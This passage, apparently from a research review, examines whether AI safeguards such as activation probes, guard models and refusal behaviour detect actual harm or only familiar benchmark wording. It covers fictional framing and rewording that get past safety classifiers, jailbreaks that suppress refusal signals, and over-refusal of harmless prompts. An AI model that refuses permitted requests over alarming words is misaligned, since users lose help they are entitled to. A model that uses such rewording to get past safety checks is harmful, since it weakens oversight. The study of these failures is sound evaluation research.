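An experiment could separate the effects of wording, setting and scoring by having different people write the same requests in different settings. Nobody seems to have run it. Researchers would start with, say, 200 harmful requests, each described by a short account of what the person wants. The writers would see no benchmark prompts, since people copy the examples they see. Ten benchmark authors would divide the requests among themselves, 20 each, and ten outsiders would do the same. Each writer would word every assigned request twice, once plainly and once in a fictional setting, which would produce four versions of each request and 800 prompts in all.

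Raters who didn't know who had written the prompts would first check that each one still asked for the thing described. The researchers would then send all the versions to the same models, with the same settings and number of tries. Experts in each kind of harm would rate what a person could do with the answers, again without knowing the writer or the setting.

An answer written as a story would reveal its setting, so someone would first have to put all the answers into one plain format. Eiras and colleagues found that converting responses to bullet points didn't change the human labels, which suggests this could work. Someone would still need to check separately that the conversion hadn't added or removed anything harmful.

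These invented unsafe rates, based on the experts' ratings, show how the results might look under three explanations of the gap:

| Main cause of the gap | Author, plain | Outsider, plain | Author, fictional | Outsider, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors' wording | 4% | 40% | 8% | 45% |
| Fictional setting | 4% | 6% | 60% | 62% |
| Automated judges' errors on fiction | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

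The two causes might also work only in combination. If the rates were 4%, 6%, 8% and 60%, fiction would rarely get past a model's safeguards unless the prompt also avoided the authors' vocabulary. An experiment that always changes both could not show this.

A test with 200 requests would have a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way on the difference between two versions, if a fifth of the results differed between them and writers varied as much as in the earlier example of measurement error. It could detect effects as large as Karne's or those of the fictional rewrites, but not the shifts of a few points that Zhou and colleagues found for most rewordings.

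A small difference between the results for benchmark authors' prompts and outsiders' prompts would be harder to interpret. It could mean that vocabulary has little effect on models' responses, or that outsiders state harmful aims as bluntly as benchmark authors do. The raters should also score how openly each prompt states the harm, so that researchers can compare blunt and indirect prompts within each group of writers.

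## Whether safeguards recognise harm or familiar wording

If an experiment showed that a model fails more often on outsiders' wording, researchers would still disagree about why. The model's safeguards might recognise harm but sometimes miss it, or they might only recognise sentences like those in their training data. A chat model's refusals can't easily settle this, because developers rarely publish their safety training data and a model may refuse for reasons of policy. Classifiers give clearer evidence because researchers can choose every training prompt, change one feature of the test prompts, and see whether the labels change.

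### Activation probes on unseen datasets

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. To train a probe, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and save one hidden state per prompt, usually the one for the last token. They then fit a classifier that separates the two groups, without changing the model itself. In the simplest kind of probe,

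score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, and w and b are the weights and the constant that training finds. The probe flags a prompt as harmful if the score is above zero. This costs very little, since the model computes h anyway.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one public set of harmful prompts and one general collection of harmless ones, such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. On other prompts from the same two sources, accuracy was above 98%. The team then tried datasets that the probes had not trained on. These results are for four of the probes that trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, a set of harmful questions:

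| Model | Familiar datasets | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 34.2% | 29.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 41.7% | 29.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 36.2% | 21.0% | 87.6% |

Probes trained on another set, ForbiddenQuestions, did even worse. They caught at most 15.2% of AdvBench and 7.5% of HarmBench, and one caught nothing in HarmBench.

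Guessing would have caught half of the harmful prompts, so the probes must have relied on a feature that led them to classify harmful prompts as harmless. A likely candidate is whether the prompt is a question or an instruction. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and much of Alpaca consist of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well on familiar data and miss nearly all of AdvBench.

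### What a word count can match

Wang and colleagues ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they replaced the probe with naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods of classifying text. It counts how often each word appears in the harmful and harmless training prompts, and combines the counts like this:

odds of harmful = starting odds × product of (frequency in harmful prompts / frequency in harmless prompts)

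where the product runs over the words in the prompt. Suppose the starting odds are even and a prompt has three words. If the first is 20 times as common in harmful prompts, the second half as common and the third equally common, the odds are 10 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. The method can also count two- and three-word phrases, but it has no access to what any of them mean.

On familiar datasets, naive Bayes, which only counts words, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. If counting words is enough to score 95%, a probe's score of 99% is no evidence that the probe, or the model it reads, recognises harm. Probes that read a model's first layer, before much processing, also scored high, at 94% to 98%.

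But two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways, so the result doesn't prove that probes count words too. A better test uses prompts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such prompts for a different task, identifying which capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 misleading queries, the accuracy of probes on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%, and that of a word-count classifier fell from 83% to 39%. The probes evidently relied partly on surface cues and partly on something that word counts miss. For harmful requests, *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that probes beat a word-based classifier on data from an outside source.

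### Harmful prompts with the harm removed

In their second study, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones, preserving the grammar and length. The forged-note request from earlier might become "Write a colourful birthday certificate that delights an employer." The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the datasets, whereas a probe that recognised harm would have labelled them harmless.

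For the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove their original structure. The probes then correctly labelled 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning typical ways of phrasing a harmful request. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

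The result for the cleaned prompts is the strongest of these, because those prompts contain neither harm nor alarming vocabulary. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. When trained on other data, the probes also classified most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, so they may classify anything unfamiliar as harmless. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have tested this. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, the recovery would be weak evidence that they can recognise a harmless request.

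Wang and colleagues trained every probe on data in which sentence structure predicted the label. None of the harmless training prompts were built like the harmful ones, so training did not penalise the probes for relying on structure. The researchers believe the problem is inherent to probing, since different layers and kinds of classifier gave similar results, but the training data could also explain that similarity.

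More varied training helps a great deal but does not eliminate the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, and trained each probe on all but one of them. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench without having trained on it, while the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model caught 15.2% and 41.7%. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of Dolly, but it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench.

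Fomin measured the overall loss with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Llama probe's AUC was 0.996 on prompts from datasets it had trained on and 0.912 on prompts from a new dataset. The AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points for three other models.

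Part of the reason may be that datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier using the same hidden states identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. Of the 17 datasets in this analysis (Fomin merged two of the original 18), 11 contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is often enough to know the label. Fomin is cautious about cause, however. Disabling 14 dataset-specific features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated.

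Claims about probes should therefore be discounted somewhat when they rest on familiar benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin's probe on the same model correctly classified 78.6% of WildJailbreak prompts when it had not been trained on that dataset. The probes and the measures differ, so the gap gives only a rough estimate of how much familiarity with a dataset raises a probe's score.

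A probe's performance on unseen datasets also depends on how researchers prompt the model before reading its hidden state. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the message, which improved the average AUC on those datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

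### Guard models on new prompts

Guard models are much larger than probes and read the text directly. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell least, by about 6 points, which Young describes as the best generalisation.

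About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard model that lets nearly everything through will therefore look worse on the new set even if wording doesn't affect it. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's figures, correct for this by counting only harmful prompts. They are ranges because they allow for any result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

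| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The sharp drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real. But Llama Guard's apparent loss of 26 points nearly disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian caught about half in both, but it also blocked a third of the harmless ones. Its small gap between the two sets is a poor reason to choose it, since it did little better than chance on the new prompts.

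The drop in the best models has at least three possible explanations. The models may have memorised public prompts during training. They may have learned the usual wording of attacks and failed on wording they hadn't seen. Or the new requests may be harder to classify. Young favours overfitting to public benchmarks but accepts that the study can't prove contamination.

Some of the new prompts look harder, or at least more debatable. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. Young says a guard model should refuse most prompts like these, though a model that allowed them could reasonably be following a different policy. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts (kappa = 0.89), but they were applying the study's own standard of harm.

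An evaluator could separate the explanations with two tests. Rewording the public requests without changing what they ask for would test the effect of wording. Writing new requests in the old style would test for memorised prompts, since these requests would look just as much like attacks as the public ones but could not have been in the training data. Young's new prompts changed both the requests and the wording, so they can't separate the explanations.

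Young also wrote the new prompts, and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to work. Most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks that earlier researchers had collected, many of them from real users. So the drop from 91.0% to 33.8% is between well-known attacks and one researcher's new ones, not between benchmark wording and natural phrasing.

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how much unfamiliar data normally costs. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained the same 304-million-parameter classifier separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. ToxicChat, the last of them, consists of messages from real users. The figures are F1 scores out of 100:

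| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.4 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.5 | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| ToxicChat | 75.8 | 66.3 | 74.5 |

Each column uses the same test prompts, so differences within it come from the training data. Training on another dataset lowered scores by 6 to 21 points, a substantial drop but not a collapse. Islam and Surdeanu also found little overlap in vocabulary between training and test sets, even within one dataset, so shared words are unlikely to explain all of the advantage of training and testing on the same dataset. Differences in how the datasets define "unsafe" could explain some of it.

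### A detector tested on the wrong task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called protectai-v2 on two sets of prompts. Its F1 score was a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They describe this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

But protectai-v2 is a detector for prompt injection, as Fomin explains, and JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests for harmful things with no hidden instructions in them. Fomin's own test found the same pattern, with the detector catching 0% of harmful requests. An injection detector that ignores a request for malware is doing what its developers built it to do. F1 makes the result look especially dramatic, because

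F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a detector that catches nothing has a recall of zero, which makes F1 zero however well it works elsewhere.

The zero is also odd because Neves and colleagues say they took each detector's best F1 over a range of thresholds. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Either the range didn't go that low or the detector's scores all fell outside it. GuardNet, the team's own system, has an F1 of 0.714, which is only slightly better than flagging every prompt.

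Other low scores could also come from testing a detector on a task it wasn't designed for. Islam and Surdeanu report an F1 of about 8 out of 100 on AEGIS 2.0 for Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta also designed to detect attacks on a model, not harmful subjects. Before blaming a low score on wording, an evaluator should check whether the detector was meant to catch such prompts.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

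XSTest tests chat models for the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its harmless prompts cover ten ways this can happen, including figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing as little as possible, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a computer process. Comparing a model's answers to the two versions shows whether it responds to the word "kill" or to what the user wants to kill.

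These were the results for models of 2023:

| Model | Harmless: fully refused | Harmless: partly refused | Harmful: fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original safety instructions | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no such instructions | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, added safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no such instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
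| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful examples during safety training, but Meta and Mistral had not published the training data, so the researchers couldn't check.

Llama 2's behaviour fits the explanation that safeguards react to familiar wording. With its original instructions, it fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put violent or criminal words in an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game. It usually recognised that the setting was safe and refused anyway, so a failure to understand the request can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 refused nearly all the harmful prompts but answered over 90% of harmless ones that share most of their words, which is evidence that its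 safeguards don't respond to wording alone. Nearly all the harmless prompts it refused asked for private details of fictional characters, so those refusals may reflect an overcautious privacy rule more than a reaction to single words.

Recent models get very different results on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its harmless prompts. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that people designed to provoke refusals, the range was 15.2% to 45.2%. Models may have become better at telling harm from alarming words, and FalseReject may be a harder test. Or developers may have trained on XSTest, which has been public since 2023, and on prompts like it. As with harmful prompts, a good score on an old public test is consistent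 with either explanation.

Not every refusal of a legitimate request comes from its wording. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of biology prompts designed as legitimate research requests. The models' developers may have decided to be strict about the whole subject, in which case rewording a prompt would not help much if the subject was still recognisable.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

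The probes' reliance on wording doesn't show that the underlying language models rely on it too. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. But their objection to the probes applies here too, because counting words is enough to do well on such prompts. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a fairer test.

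In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for the difference inside the models. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole input, which includes fixed formatting after the message. At each point, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the hidden states for requests the model handled wrongly.

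At the end of the user's message, the model's internal representations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the whole input, they grouped requests by whether the model refused. Models therefore seem to register harm first and settle on refusal slightly later, so they can judge harm correctly and still make the wrong decision about refusing.

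These groupings could still reflect wording, because harmful requests tend to resemble one another whether or not a model refuses them. A second experiment gives stronger evidence, as it changed the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction,

d = average hidden state for harmful requests − average hidden state for harmless requests

and a refusal direction in a similar way. The two were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of only about 0.1 for Llama 2. They then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" or "No", and added one direction or the other to its hidden states.

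The model was asked whether requests were harmful. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to have made the model produce words typical of a refusal, even when this meant calling a harmful request harmless. If it represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

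A reader of the forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since refusing would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, prompting refusal words without any broader decision to decline. This fits their main argument that refusing is partly separate from recognising harm.

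This work partly supports the view that refusals follow wording. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal largely intact. Wording could therefore affect whether a model refuses without affecting whether it recognises harm, which would make refusal rates an unreliable measure of that recognition. But the finding also counts against Golchin's stronger claim that models have learned artificial cues instead of learning to detect malicious intent, because it suggests that some models detect the harm and answer anyway.

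The harm signal also worked on some disguised requests. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A follow-up, *HARC* (2026), again found separate directions for harm and refusal, but showed that jailbreaks can suppress both, so rewording can still weaken the harm signal.

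*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traced over-refusal to harmless phrases in harmful training examples. In the model's hidden states, wrongly refused requests were closer to those phrases than correctly answered ones were. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a request can be close to these harmless phrases and still be far from harmful requests. Both results fit a model that correctly represents a request as harmless but refuses it because of familiar wording.

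### Small classifiers around large models

Most of the evidence for reliance on wording comes from small systems. The probes are tiny, Young's guard models have at most 9 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues studied early Llama and Qwen models. These systems' failures may not carry over to frontier models, which train on far more varied text and can often reason about a request before answering. However, using a larger model didn't reliably improve the probes. In the first table above, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer harmful prompts than the one on the 8B version, probably because both were trained on the same narrow data.

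Small classifiers still affect users of frontier models, because developers use them to screen the model's inputs and outputs. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that, on the hard version of OR-Bench, an input classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the over-refusal. Classifiers could also cause a phrasing gap. If a reworded request gets past a classifier that would have blocked the original, the product's unsafe rate can rise even if the model treats both wordings alike. Evaluators therefore need to record which safeguard stopped each request.

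Detecting a harmful request doesn't guarantee a safe response. *Latent Safety Probes* therefore treats the two as separate claims that need separate evidence. A probe can correctly flag requests that the model would have refused anyway, but its accuracy on those requests doesn't show whether it would catch harmful requests that the model answers.

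## What prompts taken from people outside the team show

If safeguards depend on familiar wording, they should fail more often with people who have never seen a safety benchmark and aren't trying to get past a safeguard. Human red-teamers choose their own words, but they are trying to get past one. OpenAI's replayed conversations contain real messages, but outsiders see only the totals. Other researchers have tested models on ordinary people's words or imitations of them. Realistic wording was associated with much worse results in some of these studies, but it made almost no difference in the closest comparison. Most of the studies measure bad advice, such as telling a patient in an emergency to wait, so they provide only indirect evidence about how models handle harmful requests.

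The studies also differ in how directly their prompts come from people. Some use messages exactly as users sent them. In one, people described in their own words a situation that doctors had invented. In others, a language model rewrote forum posts or imitated a patient. These model-written prompts are weaker evidence, because they may be no closer to how real patients write than a benchmark author's prompts are.

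### Messages that users really sent

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test safeguards on real messages. The researchers randomly sampled the opening messages people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7.1% of the messages were toxic, including the 1.75% that were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. Roughly three quarters of the toxic messages were therefore not jailbreaks.

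OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and another tool, Perspective, caught 2.7%. A small language model caught 37.2% after training on six older datasets and 68.7% after training on half of ToxicChat. Most earlier work on toxicity detection had used text from social media or from language models, where views are stated more directly than when people ask a chatbot for something. Lin and colleagues didn't test the tools on prompts that benchmark authors had written for chatbots, so their results show that a detector built for one kind of text can miss toxicity in another, which is a broader problem than the phrasing gap. The tools are also long out of date.

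Recent models do much better on real messages, at least when the request is harmless. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, found 14,727 English prompts about digital security and privacy in WildChat, which had grown to 3.2 million conversations. They picked 270 that asked for advice and sent each one ten times to each of five models. Three language models scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a checklist of what a correct answer should contain. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7, which counts as good, on 98% of the prompts. The figure was 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% for Claude Opus 4.7, 77% for Qwen 3 and 47% for Llama 4.

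The strongest models evidently had little trouble with users' wording. But Kim and colleagues didn't test the models on expert-written questions for comparison, so Llama 4's low score could be due to the wording or to the model being weaker. They also removed conversations flagged as toxic and prompts that began with known jailbreak phrases, which probably excluded many harmful requests.

Some harmful requests remained. In a sample of 450 prompts, 50 from each of nine subject areas, 31 asked for help attacking a person or system or getting round a platform's rules. A few of these users gave a professional or educational reason for wanting something that would also help an attacker, and a reader can't tell from the message whether the reason is true. This makes natural phrasing and adversarial rewrites harder to separate in real data than in the invented example of the doctor's note.

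Using real messages doesn't make the judges reliable either. The three judges scored the same ten Llama 4 replies to a prompt that called for a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted four failures to refuse, GPT 5.5 counted three and Claude Opus 4.7 counted one.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used published tests and real conversations to assess Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On two of the four published tests, Ash and six general-purpose models all scored nearly perfectly. On a test about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, 6.2% of Ash's responses contained potentially harmful content, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for the other models. Adding a one-sentence pretext to the self-harm prompts raised Ash's rate on them from 0.4% to 10.0%.

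The team then had a language model search 20,000 random conversations with Ash for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. It flagged 800, of which Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 of the others, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.75%.

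Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that failures probably occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That figure is low mainly because few conversations involve suicide or self-harm. A chatbot that failed in 39% of those conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of handling six in a row correctly.

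The published tests mostly counted harmful content, while the audit counted missing crisis resources, so the difference between their rates wouldn't measure the effect of phrasing. But the audit found wording that a test author would be unlikely to invent. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the level of danger. The safety classifier did not flag the user's later messages when they contained only the code.

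### The same medical cases in people's own words

The best evidence from people writing freely about the same cases comes from a randomised study of medical advice published in *Nature Medicine*. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. In the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most participants consulted one of three language models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

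The researchers also gave the written scenarios and the questions directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Given the written case | In conversation with a participant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | −29.0 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | −32.2 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | −17.6 points |

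Much of the loss may come from missing information rather than phrasing. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A model that isn't given a symptom is responding to a different case. The task also changed, since the direct test asked the model for relevant conditions, while a participant might ask only whether stress could be the cause.

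Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain and received opposite advice. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Wording alone may have caused the difference, but with a single pair of conversations, random variation between replies could explain it just as well.

Participants who used models did worse than the control group. Fewer than 34.5% of them named a relevant condition in their final answers, although the models had mentioned one in about 69% of conversations. More than half of the failures to name a relevant condition therefore happened after the model had mentioned one. A test that scores only the model's reply can't detect those failures, whoever writes the prompt.

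The team repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose. All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but the result is still a reason for caution about any study that uses a model to imitate users.

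### Forum posts and machine rewrites

VEILED-SH, the benchmark of indirect messages about suicide, self-harm and distress, mixes human and machine wording. Before final exclusions it had 10,438 prompts. For 3,975 of these (38%), Tan and colleagues kept the wording of the original forum posts and removed only identifying details. The rest are machine rewrites, each in the voice of an invented person. About a tenth of the rewrites changed how serious the message sounded. Mental-health practitioners also told the team about coded terms that young people use, such as "barcode" for self-harm scars.

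Tan and colleagues tested five models on 2,001 of the prompts: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, GPT 5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians each labelled the same 30 cases, and the team used each person's labels to build an automated profile. For any prompt, the profile lists what a good response should do, such as offering support or asking a follow-up question. The results measure how well responses align with these profiles, not how often they are unsafe. A response is fully aligned with a profile if a judge finds that it is appropriate and does everything on the list.

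GPT 5.6 Terra's responses were fully aligned with the peer-support profiles 64.8% to 90.5% of the time and with the clinician profiles 37.0% to 77.7% of the time. Every model's scores varied more between profiles than scores on any one profile varied between models, partly because some profiles require more. On the strictest profile, 51% to 60% of responses were appropriate but incomplete and only 11% to 13% failed outright, so low scores don't necessarily mean dangerous responses.

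The models offered support at least 90.5% of the time when a profile called for it, but they asked a follow-up question in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases that needed one. This is a weakness with indirect messages, because a follow-up question is often the only way to find out what a hint means. The models did worst when a profile called for declining a request, which they did at most 29.1% of the time. However, few prompts called for this, and nearly all the clinician cases came from one profile.

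None of these results show that indirect wording caused the failures, because the benchmark has no versions of the same messages that state the risk openly. A model that doesn't ask a follow-up question after a hint might not ask one after a plain statement either.

The forum posts and the rewrites offer the closest thing to a comparison of wording. The five models' scores were further apart on the rewrites than on the original posts. Tan and colleagues suggest that the rewriting models may have introduced consistent stylistic patterns that affected the scores. But the two groups of prompts also differed in source, severity and what the profiles called for. Even the original posts don't quite show how people would naturally write to a chatbot, because the posters were writing to other people.

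### Typos, tone and imitated patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They used Reddit posts asking for medical advice and a smaller set of cancer cases that GPT-4 had generated. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks by simple rules, and had Llama 3 8B make the language more uncertain or more "colourful", meaning dramatic or emotional. They then compared the advice that four models, including GPT-4, gave on the original and altered messages.

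The table shows some of the results for advice on whether patients could manage at home. The figures are increases over the unaltered messages, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |

Typos had no significant effect on whether models wrongly advised against seeing a doctor or having a test. Colourful language had the largest effects, but the colourful messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. Llama may have added details to them that a doctor would take into account. If so, the models were right to change their advice.

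In a follow-up a year later, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this by having ten physicians assess original and altered cases, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case. GPT-4o, which also wrote the alterations, agreed with the physicians' majority advice 91.7% of the time on the original cases and about 10 percentage points less often on the colourful versions. In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the change, the models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, averaged over two changes of tone and two changes to the patient's gender.

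This is good evidence that the models reacted to details that physicians disregarded, although none of the five models is recent. The physicians' accuracy on these cases changed by only 0.8 points, but that is less impressive because the team had selected cases on which the physicians' advice was stable. The altered messages led models to recommend too little care in 2025, but often led to more unnecessary care in 2026. This inconsistency fits the view that wording is a source of measurement error better than the view that unfamiliar wording always makes models less careful.

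The closest comparison between test authors' wording and more natural wording found very little difference. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) responds to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That report used exam-style prompts, which made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested five models on 17 cases of their own, and the models scored 6.4 points higher on patient-style messages than on exam-style prompts. But the answer format changed along with the wording, so either could have caused the improvement.

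For a second experiment they used 60 cases from the original study. A language model rewrote each case as a message from a patient, with instructions to add and remove no facts. A physician who hadn't seen any of the models' answers checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave acceptable advice at these rates:

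| | Model must choose a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Patient-style wording had a small effect that changed direction with the answer format. It lowered the failure rate by 2.6 points when the models had to choose a letter and raised it by 1.9 points when they could answer freely. The comparison is imperfect because the original letter format also included other exam instructions, such as the ban on questions.

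The answer format mattered much more in the four clearest emergencies. With patient-style messages, the models underestimated the urgency in 21% of responses when they chose a letter and in 50% when they answered freely. All the free answers that underestimated it told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the judges recorded as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Much of the apparent danger therefore came from fitting ordinary advice to a four-point scale.

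No patient wrote these messages, however. The language model had to include every fact from the original case, but when Bean and colleagues examined a set of participants' first messages, half left something out.

### What users don't mention

An answer can be unsafe because the prompt leaves out a fact about the user, even if the model responds sensibly to everything in the prompt. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?* (2026), collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and had GPT-4o turn them into general questions, which kept the subjects people had raised but not their wording. One of the questions was how to get in shape for a big event. Advice that suits a healthy 27-year-old runner could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

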